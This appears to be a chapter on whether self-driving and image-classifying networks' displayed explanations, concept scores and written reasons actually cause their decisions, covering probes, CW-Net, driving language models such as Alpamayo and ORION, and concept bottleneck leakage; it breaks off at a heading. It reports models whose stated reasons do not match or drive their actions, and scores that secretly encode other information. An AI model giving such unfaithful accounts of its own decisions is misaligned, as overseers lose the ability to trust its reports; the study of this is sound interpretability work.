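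Elluswamy thinks that extra outputs help the network learn the right connections, and there are good reasons to agree. A network that learns two numbers from two billion tokens can easily pick up coincidences. In a June 2026 talk, Elluswamy gives the example of a network that brakes because tree branches are shaking. If the same h must also produce a correct three-dimensional scene, training pushes f to keep track of vehicles and people. This gives g a clear signal for "pedestrian", which it may well learn to use because the signal predicts what human drivers do.

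Displays also help with debugging. Suppose a self-driving car parks too close to a white car. An engineer can check whether the reconstructed scene shows the white car in the wrong place. If it does, a mistake in f is a likely cause, since it would affect both the display and the parking. A separate camera system with its own software could not provide this clue.

Tesla's Reality View, a feature of version 15 of its driving software, shows passengers a much richer picture than boxes and lines. The Chinese motoring account 底盘研究组 (2026) describes it in *特斯拉实时AI建模的端到端架构，核心技术难点在哪*. Older displays passed a list of detected objects to software like a video-game engine, which drew a stock model for each. Reality View instead uses a small decoder to turn the network's internal representation directly into live video, with shadows and details of buildings. It reportedly needs only half of one of the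 accelerators on the car's chip. The account concludes that the picture directly reflects how well the AI understands its surroundings.

That may be roughly right about f, although a decoder trained to produce realistic streets also learns what streets usually look like and could fill in some details itself. The picture reveals much less about g. In the old design, the planner worked from the objects on the list, whereas the new picture is far more lifelike but less closely connected to the steering.

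Elluswamy says in the 2025 talk that only the control actions matter in the car and that everything else is "auxiliary", though it can help the network predict the right actions.

### A pedestrian on the screen

Suppose the network is very small and h contains only two numbers. The first, h₁, measures how far parked cars stick out into the lane, and the second, h₂, measures how strongly the image suggests a pedestrian. The display shows a pedestrian whenever h₂ is above 0.5. The car steers left by 5 × h₁ degrees, and h₂ has no effect on the steering.

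On one street, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and f computes h = (0.6, 0.9). We can then delete each number in turn by setting it to zero:

| | h₁ | h₂ | Display | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 0.6 | 0.9 | Pedestrian | 3° left |
| h₂ deleted | 0.6 | 0 | Blank | 3° left |
| h₁ deleted | 0 | 0.9 | Pedestrian | Straight ahead |

The display correctly shows a pedestrian that the network has detected, and the car moves away from them. But deleting h₂ blanks the display and leaves the steering unchanged, so the detection shown on the screen had no effect on the manoeuvre.

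If pedestrians in this town usually step out from between parked cars, passengers could watch the display for months and see the car move left almost every time a pedestrian appeared. Everything on the display would be true, but it would be as misleading as the loan screener's income line. On a street without parked cars, the display would show a pedestrian just as clearly while the car drove straight at them.

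An engineer investigating that collision could still use the display to rule out one explanation, that information about the pedestrian never reached h. The fault must then lie in what the network did with that information. A blank display would be harder to interpret, because the information might be missing from h or r might be bad at reading it.

### Readable but unused

Real representations contain far more than two numbers, and information about a pedestrian may be spread across many of them. To find it, researchers train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to read some property from a network's internal activity without changing the network. A display that engineers attach to a finished driving network is a kind of probe, and Elluswamy calls Tesla's extra outputs probes.

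What a successful probe shows depends on how powerful it is. As the talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up* explains, an arbitrarily powerful probe only measures the *mutual information* between a property and the representation, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If c is whether a pedestrian is present, this is I(c; h). But h is computed from the images x, so it can't contain more information about the pedestrian than they do:

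I(c; h) ≤ I(c; x)

A powerful enough probe could find a pedestrian in the raw images, before the driving network has processed them, which is a reason to prefer very simple probes. If a simple probe succeeds, the network has probably at least partly separated pedestrians from everything else, though it may not use the result.

Yanai Elazar and colleagues, including Jacovi and Goldberg, tested this in *Amnesic Probing* (2021) using BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They trained a simple probe to read a property such as a word's part of speech, then removed the component of BERT's internal activity that the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes, each trained on what was left, until a simple probe could no longer read the property. They then checked whether BERT had become worse at predicting words. As a control, they removed the same number of components at random,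 since any large deletion might do damage.

Removing part-of-speech information made BERT's predictions much worse. Removing information about where phrases begin and end made almost no difference, although probes could read it. Across the properties tested, how well a probe could read a property did not predict how much BERT relied on it. In 2023, Nora Belrose and colleagues developed LEACE, a more precise way of erasing a property, and used it to erase part of speech from every layer of larger language models and measure how much the models depended on it.

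Both methods remove only what a simple probe can read, so a network might still use traces of the property in a more complicated form. If the predictions don't change, that is good evidence that the network doesn't use the readable form, but not that it makes no use of the property at all.

Engineers could run the same experiment on a driving network. They would erase from h the information about pedestrians that the display reads, pass the altered h to g, and see whether the car still brakes. They would also need to erase a similar amount of unrelated information for comparison. If the car brakes as before without the pedestrian information, the display has been showing information that the decision didn't use.

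Elluswamy's talks describe a different intervention that Tesla can already carry out. The company has trained another network to generate realistic video for all of a car's cameras, and the driving network can drive in this simulated world. Engineers can take a recorded scene and make one vehicle cut in front of the car while the others move as before. Tesla uses this to test whether the car responds safely. If the car brakes only in the altered version, the test also shows that the vehicle caused the braking. It does not show whether the driving network used the same information as the display.

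### Making the decision use the display

A designer can avoid some of this uncertainty by making the system base its decision on the readable output. The self-driving company Waabi (2024) describes a system that generates many candidate paths, predicts the occupancy of the space relevant to each one, and selects the path with the best score. An error in the predicted occupancy can therefore change where the vehicle goes.

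The *Concept-Wrapper Network*, or CW-Net, does something similar with named situations. Researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional built it, and Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. They started with a planner that Motional had trained on 80 hours of expert human driving. The planner receives the map, the route and the objects that a perception system has detected, and then works as follows:

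1. It generates a set of candidate paths.
2. For each path, it combines the path and the scene into a list of numbers, z.
3. A final layer turns z into a *reward*, an estimate of how closely the path resembles what a human driver would do.
4. The car follows the path with the highest reward.

The numbers in z mean nothing to a person. Kenny and colleagues replaced the final layer with two new ones:

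- Original planner: z → reward.
- CW-Net: z → concept scores → reward.

The concept scores are probabilities for situations such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The researchers used scenes labelled with these situations to train the layer that produces the scores. They trained the new reward layer to choose the same paths as the original planner and left the rest of the network unchanged. A screen in the car shows the concept scores for the chosen path as percentages.

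Kenny and colleagues call these explanations "causally faithful" because the reward layer receives only the concept scores. Two paths with the same scores must get the same reward, however much they differ in z. No information can bypass the scores at this point in the planner, which is an advantage over an auxiliary display. We know this from the design, without an experiment.

But the guarantee covers only one step. The concepts don't explain why the planner proposed some paths and not others, and Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can't explain why it classifies a situation as it does. CW-Net is also a new planner that imitates the one it replaced, so its scores explain its own choices but not necessarily the original planner's.

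In simulation, CW-Net drove almost as well as the original planner, differing by less than 1% on every measure. But in the 2024 tests, its scores were not very accurate indicators of the concepts they were named after. On average, it detected 77% of the cases in which a concept applied, but only 23% of its detections were correct. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (2026), which covers the later publication in *Nature*, is much more encouraging. It reports that training on 130 million examples lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings.

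The planner drives surprisingly well given how often its scores are wrong. Perhaps most of the candidate paths are sensible, so the reward layer can pick a good one even with inaccurate scores. Or there may be leakage, with the scores carrying useful information that isn't reflected in their names. This information could come from the candidate path, since z describes the path as well as the scene. A path that brakes hard might raise the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" because cars usually brake in scenes with that label. The score would then partly describe what the car was about to do, though passengers would read it as the reason.

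### Three surprises on a test track

Kenny and colleagues ran CW-Net in a real car with an experienced safety driver and found three situations in which the driver had misunderstood what the planner was doing.

They later simulated these situations for 120 people online and asked how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken explanation. Average agreement was 3.37 among people who saw CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 among those who saw generic ones. The effect is large, but it shows only that the explanations were plausible, not that they were faithful. According to MIT News, larger online studies using situations recorded on Las Vegas roads found that the explanations helped people predict what the car would do. The events on the track are better evidence of whether the explanations were true.

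In one set of tests, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the screen showed a high score for "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. When the driver moved the car further from them, the score fell and the car set off. This supports the screen's explanation, though the move also changed the car's distance from other things. However, for this test the researchers used a variant of CW-Net in which the concept classifier ran alongside the decision and did not feed into it. The score was helpful and may have identified the right cause, but it was an auxiliary display of the kind Tesla uses, so the argument that CW-Net is faithful by design doesn't apply to it.

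Elsewhere on the track, the car repeatedly braked beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the car stopped, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the researchers removed the cone and repeated the test, the car stopped in the same place, with almost the same pattern of speed and scores. They concluded that the planner was hallucinating a stopped vehicle.

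Removing the cone was a good test of the driver's theory and showed it was wrong, but it was a weaker test of the researchers' own explanation. Because of CW-Net's design, some combination of concept scores must have led the planner to prefer a path that stopped, but the highest score on the screen may not have been the one that made the difference. Someone could check this by setting the score for a stopped vehicle to zero in the software, leaving the others unchanged, and seeing whether the planner still chose to stop.

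The last case involved a cyclist. The car stopped safely every time, so the driver had good reason to think the planner had taken the cyclist into account. But the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1% throughout. The driver noticed this over time and began switching on self-driving mode at lower speeds.

The driver was right to be careful. The researchers found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked the inputs it needed to account for cyclists. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate safety system had overruled it and stopped the car. A picture of the detected objects would have included the cyclist, wrongly suggesting to the driver that the planner had accounted for the cyclist.

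Momchil Tomov, a researcher at Motional, gives an account of the cyclist tests which shows that the concept scores had no part in the car's braking, because the safety system bypassed them. His statement in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it" was therefore not true of the car in these tests. The scores were informative about the planner, and the driver learned from them that the planner had not been stopping the car.

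## Driving models that write reasons for their manoeuvres

Some newer driving software writes its reasons in ordinary sentences instead of giving a concept score, which is a percentage beside a fixed label such as "close to cyclist". A *driving language model*, also called a vision-language-action model, takes in camera images and outputs both text and a planned path. The path is usually a series of *waypoints*, the positions the car should reach at regular intervals over the next few seconds.

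These models usually write their reasons before they output a planned path, so the text looks like the reasoning that produced the path. Researchers test this by rewriting the text and checking whether the planned path changes.

### From sentence to path

Manalu and colleagues looked at several driving language models, which connect text and path in different ways:

- *AutoVLA* writes its reasoning and then carries on in the same way with action tokens, each of which stands for a small movement of the car. Every movement can depend on all the text and images before it.
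- *Alpamayo*, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, writes a single sentence, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side." A separate path generator then turns random noise into waypoints over many small steps, using the language model's internal record of both the images and the sentence.
- *ORION* writes three answers, which describe the scene, list the important objects and recommend an action. The language model then processes the images and answers together and produces a planning embedding, a list of numbers from which a separate planner makes the path.
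- *OmniDrive* has a planner that doesn't receive the text at all.

Manalu and colleagues left OmniDrive out of their experiments because editing its text could not have affected its path. However, *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) describes OmniDrive as writing the path itself out as text.

If the planner doesn't receive the text, the text and the plan can at best come from the same source. In the other three designs, information can reach the planner either through the text or without passing through it.

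### Rewriting the reasons

Manalu and colleagues let each model write its reasons for a scene, changed the text, and had the model plan a path from the changed version with the same images. They made five kinds of change:

- *Delete:* remove the text.
- *Filler:* replace it with meaningless symbols of the same length.
- *Swap:* insert the decision from another scene.
- *Rewrite:* have another language model change the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right".
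- *Negate:* reverse the decision with a fixed template, so that stopping for a pedestrian becomes carrying on because the way is clear.

They measured the effect of each edit by *average displacement error* (ADE), the average distance between matching waypoints on two paths. Engineers normally use ADE to compare a planned path with the one a human driver took. Here it compares the model's paths before and after the edit, so a large value means only that the edit changed the path a lot.

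Suppose a model's original waypoints are 5, 10 and 15 metres straight ahead, and an edit moves them to 5, 9 and 12 metres. The ADE is (0 + 1 + 3) ÷ 3, or 1.33 metres. After subtracting the effect of a paraphrase, say 0.2 metres, the edit's own effect is 1.13 metres. To compare models, Manalu and colleagues divide this by the distance the path moves when the cameras go blank:

effect = (ADE after edit − ADE after paraphrase) ÷ ADE with blank cameras

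If blanking the cameras moves the path by 4 metres, the effect of the edit is 28%.

The researchers used 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 from the PhysicalAI-AV dataset, both recorded on real roads. Alpamayo-R1 is an earlier version of Alpamayo-1.5. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the camera effect.

| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Rewrite | Negate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
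| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19 | 17 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26 | 17 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7 | 8 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 3 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0 | 3 | 14 | 19 | 18 |

Alpamayo-1.5 was the only model that responded strongly to all three changes of meaning. AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing or meaningless text than to a different decision, which suggests that the presence of text mattered more than its content. AutoVLA did respond somewhat to rewritten decisions, so the content of its text has some effect.

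The comparison is slightly uneven because the edits replaced different amounts of text. They replaced Alpamayo's single sentence entirely, but only the block giving reasons for the action in AutoVLA and only the justification after the recommended action in ORION. The unedited text in AutoVLA and ORION may still have indicated the original decision, which would make these two models look less sensitive to meaning than they are.

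A false sentence moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by up to 0.64 metres on average, but deleting the true one had no more effect than rewording it. The text can therefore change where the car goes, but on an ordinary drive it may rarely do so, because the path generator can apparently get most of the same information from the images.

For the same reason, an effect of 19% doesn't mean that the text accounts for a fifth of the model's decision. Blanking the cameras removes the model's whole view of the road, while editing the sentence contradicts one decision about it. The percentages are useful for comparing models, but nobody has worked out what percentage to expect from a model that properly followed its reasons.

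### Faster for a pedestrian

ADE also ignores direction. If a model speeds up when the text says it should stop, the change counts as much as braking would. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) checked direction in *VLADriveBench* by testing ORION and both versions of Alpamayo in a driving simulator. They first fed each model its own text back through the editing procedure and confirmed that its path stayed the same, except that ORION's differed by less than two millimetres.

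On an empty road, researchers replaced all three of ORION's answers with text about a pedestrian blocking the lane and the need to stop. The car drove faster, averaging 8.2 metres per second instead of 6.5. They then tried a text that ORION had written at a moment when it braked. ORION planned to slow down, covering 0.44 metres less in three seconds on average, even though the text recommended keeping the same speed. The same text with its words shuffled shortened the planned distance by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated over and over shortened it by 0.85 metres.

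So ORION's path depends on its text, but hardly at all on what the text means. ORION would therefore pass any test that only checks whether changing the report changes the decision, even though its reasons don't explain its driving.

Alpamayo-1.5 changed its plans in the direction each sentence implied. A sentence about stopping for a pedestrian shortened the distance it planned to travel over two seconds by 0.35 metres, and one about accelerating on a clear road lengthened it by 0.08 metres. These small changes add up when the model keeps replanning. After being given a sentence saying that a stationary car was blocking the lane for 5.9 seconds, it had travelled 20 metres less than usual. Alpamayo-R1 responded in the same directions but much more weakly.

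The researchers then put real obstacles on the simulated road and told Alpamayo-1.5 that the way was clear. The car always stopped without the false text, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three out of four. When a stopped car filled the lane, the false text had no effect and Alpamayo-1.5 stopped every time. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the text can override the images when an obstacle is hard to see, but not when it is obvious.

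These effects would probably differ in size on real roads. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real video, so it may interpret a simulator's images less well and rely on the text more than usual. Nguyen and colleagues treat their figures for Alpamayo as upper limits. ORION learned to drive in this same simulator, so unfamiliar images are a less likely explanation for its strange responses.

### Agreement without dependence

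AutoVLA and ORION look much better when researchers check only whether the text matches the path. Manalu and colleagues took scenes in which a model had written that it would go left or right, and checked which side its path reached. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes (93%), and Alpamayo-1.5's in only 71 of 155 PhysicalAI-AV scenes (46%). On this test, AutoVLA appears to describe its driving more accurately than Alpamayo-1.5, even though it made less use of the meaning of its text.

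Nguyen and colleagues found the same reversal when they compared stated changes of speed with planned ones. ORION's text and path agreed 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the situation and the distance. Alpamayo-1.5's almost always agreed in some situations, but only 13% of the time when a stopped car was 10 to 20 metres away in its lane.

The text and the path can agree without one depending on the other whenever they share a source, as with the loan screener. AutoVLA, for example, receives a driving instruction along with the images. An instruction to turn left can lead to both a sentence about turning left and a path that turns left.

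The reverse case, dependence without agreement, can occur when the text shifts the path slightly but something else shifts it more. Alpamayo often writes about a "nudge", a small sideways movement within or just outside the lane, and a bend in the road can easily move the car further than that. This raises a doubt about the 71 out of 155, because Manalu and colleagues judge the direction from where the path ends.

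If they measure the endpoint relative to the car's original heading, as engineers usually do, a car that travels a distance s round a bend of radius R ends up about s²/2R to one side. Over 50 metres on a gentle bend with a radius of 500 metres, that is 2.5 metres. Suppose the model writes that the car is nudging left, and the car moves half a metre to the left while following such a bend to the right. The car has done what the model wrote, but its path ends 2 metres to the right, so they would count it as a contradiction.

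When bends in the road move cars further than nudges do, about half the paths will match the model's statements whether or not it does what it writes. The results for Alpamayo-1.5 (46%) and Alpamayo-R1 (49%) are both so close to half that they could be chance. AutoVLA's left and right paths end a median of 7 metres apart, so many of its statements were probably about turns rather than nudges, and turns are much easier to score.

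Bends in the road may not explain everything, because left and right bends should roughly cancel out over many scenes, and the median endpoints of Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths still differed by only a centimetre. But if endpoints vary by several metres from road to road, a consistent half-metre nudge could be hard to detect in 155 scenes.

A fairer test would compare two paths in the same scene, one planned after "nudge left" and one after "nudge right". Both paths would follow the same bend, so any sideways difference between them would come from the text. Manalu and colleagues made such edits, but they report how far apart the paths were, not which was further left.

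Their experiments with altered images come closer. Manalu and colleagues erased the object that each model had named as its reason, along with its shadow and reflections. The new text consistently stopped mentioning the object, which is good evidence that the models' reasons respond to what the cameras show. But the path didn't always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but its path hardly changed. A bend can't explain this. The researchers don't say how often it happened.

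The match was poor near the stopped car in the simulator because Alpamayo-1.5 braked early and was already crawling when it came near the car, while its text still gave slowing down as the decision. The measure counts this as disagreement, though a passenger would probably think the sentence was fine.

There is therefore strong evidence, at least for ORION, that the manoeuvres agree with the written reasons without depending on their meaning. The evidence that Alpamayo-1.5's manoeuvres depend on the meaning of its reasons but don't agree with them is weaker, because both measures of agreement can give a low score to a model that is doing what it wrote.

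### Five sentences at a green light

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, reached the opposite conclusion about Alpamayo-1.5. They took a scene in which the car was accelerating straight through a green light and replaced the model's reasoning with five false versions, in which the car should be cautious about an approaching pedestrian, brake for a red light, accelerate hard, turn left or turn right. If the text affected the driving, the five paths should have diverged, but they stayed close together. Chembu and colleagues describe the model's reasoning as "ornamental".

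The difference likely has several causes. They tested only one scene, an open junction with a clear green light. Nguyen and colleagues had found that text loses its influence when the images are unambiguous, so almost any sentence may have had little effect on Alpamayo-1.5 in this scene. Manalu and colleagues' figures are averages over hundreds of scenes, which could include many where the text had no effect.

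Chembu and colleagues also judged the result by looking at plots of the paths. The largest average effect that Manalu and colleagues found was 0.64 metres along the path and about 2 metres at its end. Lines that close together might well look bunched on a plot covering several tens of metres of driving.

Neither of these explains why the five sentences still made no visible difference when Chembu and colleagues also hid the images and the car's past movement from Alpamayo-1.5. A path generator that receives the text should respond to it at least a little when it has no other information. Perhaps the false text never reached the path generator in this set-up. Repeating the procedure on a scene where others have shown that the text changes the path could test this.

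A second model, OpenREAD, behaved more as expected. Its paths stayed together when it had the images, spread out somewhat without them, and spread further when data on its past movement was also removed. That fits a model that plans from the images when it has them and uses the text when it doesn't.

The single scene shows only that Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning doesn't always affect its path, and the two larger studies give good reason to think that the reasoning sometimes does.

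### Driving well without reasons

Before these studies, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, proposed a general explanation, the *Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis*. They suggest that ordinary training teaches driving models to plan from simple text data about the car's speed, past movement and route, and to produce the reasoning as a by-product.

To test this, they collected about 50,000 examples of real driving and had GPT-4.1, a language model, write reasons for what the human driver did. They then trained versions of a model with and without different kinds of information and scored how well each planned the next three seconds:

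| What the model learned from | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Images, text data and reasons | 92.6 |
| Images and text data | 92.6 |
| Text data only | 92.9 |
| Images and reasons only | 54.6 |

The model with no visual input did as well as any other. Over three seconds, most cars carry on much as they were, so speed and past movement are enough to predict their path. The last score compares the model's path with the human driver's. When a simulated car followed the plans instead, the model without text data did better, scoring 79.2.

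As Manalu and colleagues point out, the comparisons in the table show whether learning to write reasons makes a model drive better, not whether a given model uses the reasons it writes. One model could rely on its written reasons while another reached equally good paths in a different way. But Song and colleagues also ran a test that addresses whether a model uses what it writes. They replaced the stated decision of the model trained on everything with an incompatible one from another scene, then let the model continue to the path. Its score fell only from 92.6 to 92.4, when it should have dropped sharply if the path had followed the new decision.

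They also reversed the car's past sideways movement without changing the images, so that a car that had been moving left appeared to have been moving right. In every sample they inspected, the text still gave correct reasons for going left, but the path went right. In these cases, the text followed the images and the path followed the movement data.

Song and colleagues think their results reflect a basic feature of how people currently train these models. They found the same pattern in several models, and an extra stage of training that rewarded accurate paths didn't help. But Alpamayo-1.5's responses to edited text show that the hypothesis isn't true of every driving language model. It may apply most to models that receive detailed movement data and only plan a few seconds ahead, since that task requires little reasoning in words.

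### Rewarding agreement

One remedy is to reward a model during training when its reasons match its path. NVIDIA used such a reward for Alpamayo-1.5, which may be why it responds to edited text more consistently than Alpamayo-R1. Manalu and colleagues say that the two models differ only in this final stage of training, but Nguyen and colleagues say that Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger language model and learned from more data. If so, the reward may explain only part of the difference in consistency.

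Rewarding agreement between a model's text and its planned path doesn't necessarily make the path depend on the text. A model that writes "slow down" and then plans to speed up can earn the reward by learning to slow down after writing this, or by learning to write "speed up" in scenes where it was going to speed up anyway. Both changes make the text and path agree, but only the first makes the path depend on the text.

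Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, built a more demanding reward. Their model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision before it plans a path. A second model, called Pinocchio, checks five links:

1. Does the description fit the images?
2. Does the justification fit the description?
3. Does the decision fit the justification?
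4. Does the path fit the decision?
5. Does the path fit the justification?

On about 20,000 driving scenes in Germany, where the model had not trained, all five links held in 61.4% of its outputs. When the researchers rewarded only accurate paths, the figure fell to 43.4%, but the paths were slightly more accurate, with an average error of 4.17 metres instead of 4.32. These results call for some caution because Gemini, a language model from Google, both judged them and provided the labels that Pinocchio learned from. The trained model may partly have learned what Gemini judges to be consistent, though Gemini's judgements mostly agreed with those of human annotators.

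The researchers hoped that more consistent reasoning would help in unusual situations, so they added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their model identified the hazard in its reasoning and responded with a suitable path in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. That is about five scenes against three, so the 1.6-fold improvement they report could easily be luck.

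Foutter and colleagues say their reward can't guarantee that the path depends on the text. All five links would hold if the path followed from the text, but they could also hold if the path bypassed it. They also tried a reward that involved swapping in reasoning from elsewhere, which comes closer to rewarding dependence itself, but consistency hardly improved, at 43.9%. To find out whether any of these rewards made the path depend on the reasons, someone would need to edit the trained models' text and see where the cars went.

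The reward may also worsen performance on tasks other than driving. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models about cause and effect in a traffic scene. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 37% correctly, while the general-purpose model from the family NVIDIA built it on answered 71%. Chembu and colleagues suspect that rewarding consistency tied Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning too closely to familiar kinds of driving. This is a guess based on three models with different rewards, and they didn't retrain any of them to test it.

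### Committing to a decision

Zhang and colleagues tried to make the driving plan depend on what the model states. Their model, Commit2Drive, has to state one of four decisions about speed (stop, slow down, keep going or accelerate) and a target, such as the speed to reach. The planner looks up this *commitment* in a small table of learned codes and takes the matching code as an input. It also receives information from the images, so it could still learn to ignore the commitment.

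Zhang and colleagues prevent this mainly through the training examples. In ordinary driving data, each scene comes with one decision and one path, so a planner can learn the right path from the scene alone. They added paths for the other decisions that would be safe and legal in the same scene. When the same road appears with one path for slowing down and another for accelerating, the planner can tell which to produce only from the commitment.

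When the researchers forced a different decision on the model, its path changed to match on at least 99% of frames, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive, the earlier model they built on. MindDrive's decision is supposed to select one of several paths, but on 86% of frames those paths all amounted to the same decision, so the selection made little difference.

Because the decision was forced, this is evidence that the planned path depends on the stated decision, not only that the two agree. They also disagreed less often in Commit2Drive, on 1.8% of frames compared with 83.5% for MindDrive. In an earlier stage of training, leaving out the added paths raised the mismatch from 2% to 25%, a bigger effect than removing the table of codes or the special training objectives.

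Making the path follow the decision helps only if the decision is sound. When MindDrive's text and path disagreed on recorded drives, the text was wrong in 71% of cases and the path in 13%. Commit2Drive therefore uses what its cameras detect to rule out unsafe or illegal decisions before it chooses one. It drove slightly better than MindDrive in the researchers' own tests, but a detection error could still lead to a bad decision, which the planner would then carry out.

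The commitment is also narrower than a passenger might think, because it excludes steering and applies only to the plan made at that moment. The researchers describe the connection as learned rather than guaranteed. The car keeps making new plans, and what it did differed from the stated decision on 52.4% of frames. Another model, SimLingo, made statements that differed from its own plan much more often than this model's did (49.3%), but they differed from what the car did on only 21.0% of frames. SimLingo's statements may therefore be a better guide to what the car is about to do.

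As with CW-Net's concept scores, the connection covers only the last step. The planner receives "slow down" and a target speed, but not the reasons, so forcing the decision can't show whether the reasons are true. To test a written claim that the model is slowing for a pedestrian, the researchers would have to remove the pedestrian from the scene and see whether the model still decided to slow down.

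## Image classifiers that must decide through named concepts

Commit2Drive relies on training to make its planner follow the stated decision. A stricter design gives the deciding part of the system only the report. Image classifiers of this kind first score a picture for concepts that people have named, such as "hooked beak" or "bone spur", and then choose a label from those scores alone. Researchers call them *concept bottleneck models* because anything in the image that affects the label must pass through the scores. The last step of the Concept-Wrapper Network is borrowed from this design.

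### Concepts first, then the label

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea that had fallen behind ordinary neural networks in accuracy. Their model has two parts. A concept predictor, g, turns the image x into a score for each concept, and a label predictor, f, turns the scores into a label:

ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ) = f(g(x))

The hats mark the model's predictions. The true concepts, c, and the true label, y, come from people who have annotated the training images.

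Koh and colleagues describe three ways to train the two parts:

- *Independent:* g learns to predict the concepts from images, and f separately learns to predict the label from the true concepts.
- *Sequential:* g learns first, and f then learns from g's scores.
- *Joint:* g and f learn together, by reducing a combined error.

total error = label error of f(g(x)) + λ × concept error of g(x)

The number λ sets the weight given to concept accuracy in training. At λ = 0, training does not use the concept names, and the model is an ordinary network.

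The researchers tested the design on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 yes-or-no concepts. They also tested it on 36,369 knee X-rays, which the model graded for arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten signs that radiologists look for. The X-ray error below is a typical distance from the correct grade.

| Training | Birds misidentified | X-ray error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
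| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |

Having to decide through named concepts made the models somewhat worse at classifying birds but no worse on X-rays. The bird models got only about 3% of individual concepts wrong.

A person can correct these models' concept scores by hand. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur, she can overwrite that score, run f again and see how the grade changes. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing the model's scores with the recorded true values, and correcting two of the ten concepts cut the X-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The same procedure can test whether the model would still have predicted severe arthritis if it had not scored the joint space as narrow. The result applies only to the model and not to real knees, because a sign like swelling can help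 to predict arthritis without causing it.

The scores are sufficient, complete and necessary in the sense that Jia and colleagues use for a chain of thought. But they are guaranteed to explain the decision only as numbers, and readers rely on the names attached to them. One of Koh and colleagues' results hinted at a mismatch between scores and names. When they trained an X-ray model with λ at only 0.01, replacing its scores with the true concept values made its grades slightly worse.

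### A score of 0.91 and a score of 0.97

Suppose a classifier has to tell gulls from terns, which are equally common, and its only concept is "has wings". All the birds have wings, so a model that used only this fact would be right half the time. But suppose the concept predictor g scores every gull at 0.91 and every tern at 0.97. A reader sees "has wings: yes" each time, but the label predictor f can learn to answer "tern" above 0.94 and "gull" below it, and be right about every bird. This is called leakage, meaning that the scores carry information that the concept's name doesn't cover.

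Nobody has to design such a code, because joint training rewards it. A common way to measure error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. If every bird scores 0.97 for wings, the concept error is only 0.030, but f has to guess the species and its error is 0.693. Splitting the scores doubles the concept error and almost removes the label error:

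| Scores for "has wings" | Concept error | Label error | Total when λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 for every bird | 0.030 | 0.693 | 0.724 |
| 0.91 for gulls, 0.97 for terns | 0.062 | about 0 | 0.062 |

The split helps until λ reaches about 22, and a narrower split, between 0.96 and 0.97, helps until λ reaches about 134. A heavier weight on concept accuracy can therefore narrow the gap between the values used in the code without removing the benefit of using it.

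Suppose someone checks a photograph of a gull, sees a score of 0.91 for "has wings", and raises it to 1 because the bird plainly has wings. The score is now above 0.94, so the label changes from "gull" to "tern". The correction was accurate, but it made the label wrong. After seeing the label change with the "has wings" score, the person could easily conclude that the model tells terns from gulls by their wings.

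### One concept or the other

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) show this happening in trained models. They made artificial data with two yes-or-no concepts and a label that is "yes" if concept one, concept two or both are present. The concepts fully determine the label, so a model can get every answer right without leakage. They then compared the scores three models gave to concept one.

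In a model with independent training and rounded scores, the scores for concept one clustered near 0 and 1 according to whether the concept was present, apart from some uncertain cases near 0.5. In a joint model with λ = 1, the scores also varied with concept two and with the label, although the model detected concept one about as accurately as the first model did. With λ = 0.01, the scores for concept one strongly predicted both the label and concept two, and they were distributed more like the label than like concept one.

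When an example has only concept two, the score for concept one should look the same as for an example with neither concept, because concept one is absent from both. If the scores differ, f can compute the answer to the whole OR question from a number labelled "concept one".

Two models that classified pictures of coloured solids show how hard leakage can be to detect. One had λ = 0.1 and the other λ = 0.01, and both got essentially every concept and label right. Parisini and colleagues then replaced all the concept scores with the exact true values. The scores were already on the correct side of one half, so a reader would have seen the same yes-or-no answers as before. The λ = 0.1 model stayed at 100% label accuracy, but the λ = 0.01 model fell to about 33%, because it had relied largely on differences between scores on the same side of one half, which the replacement removed.

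### One clinical sign that did the work of ten

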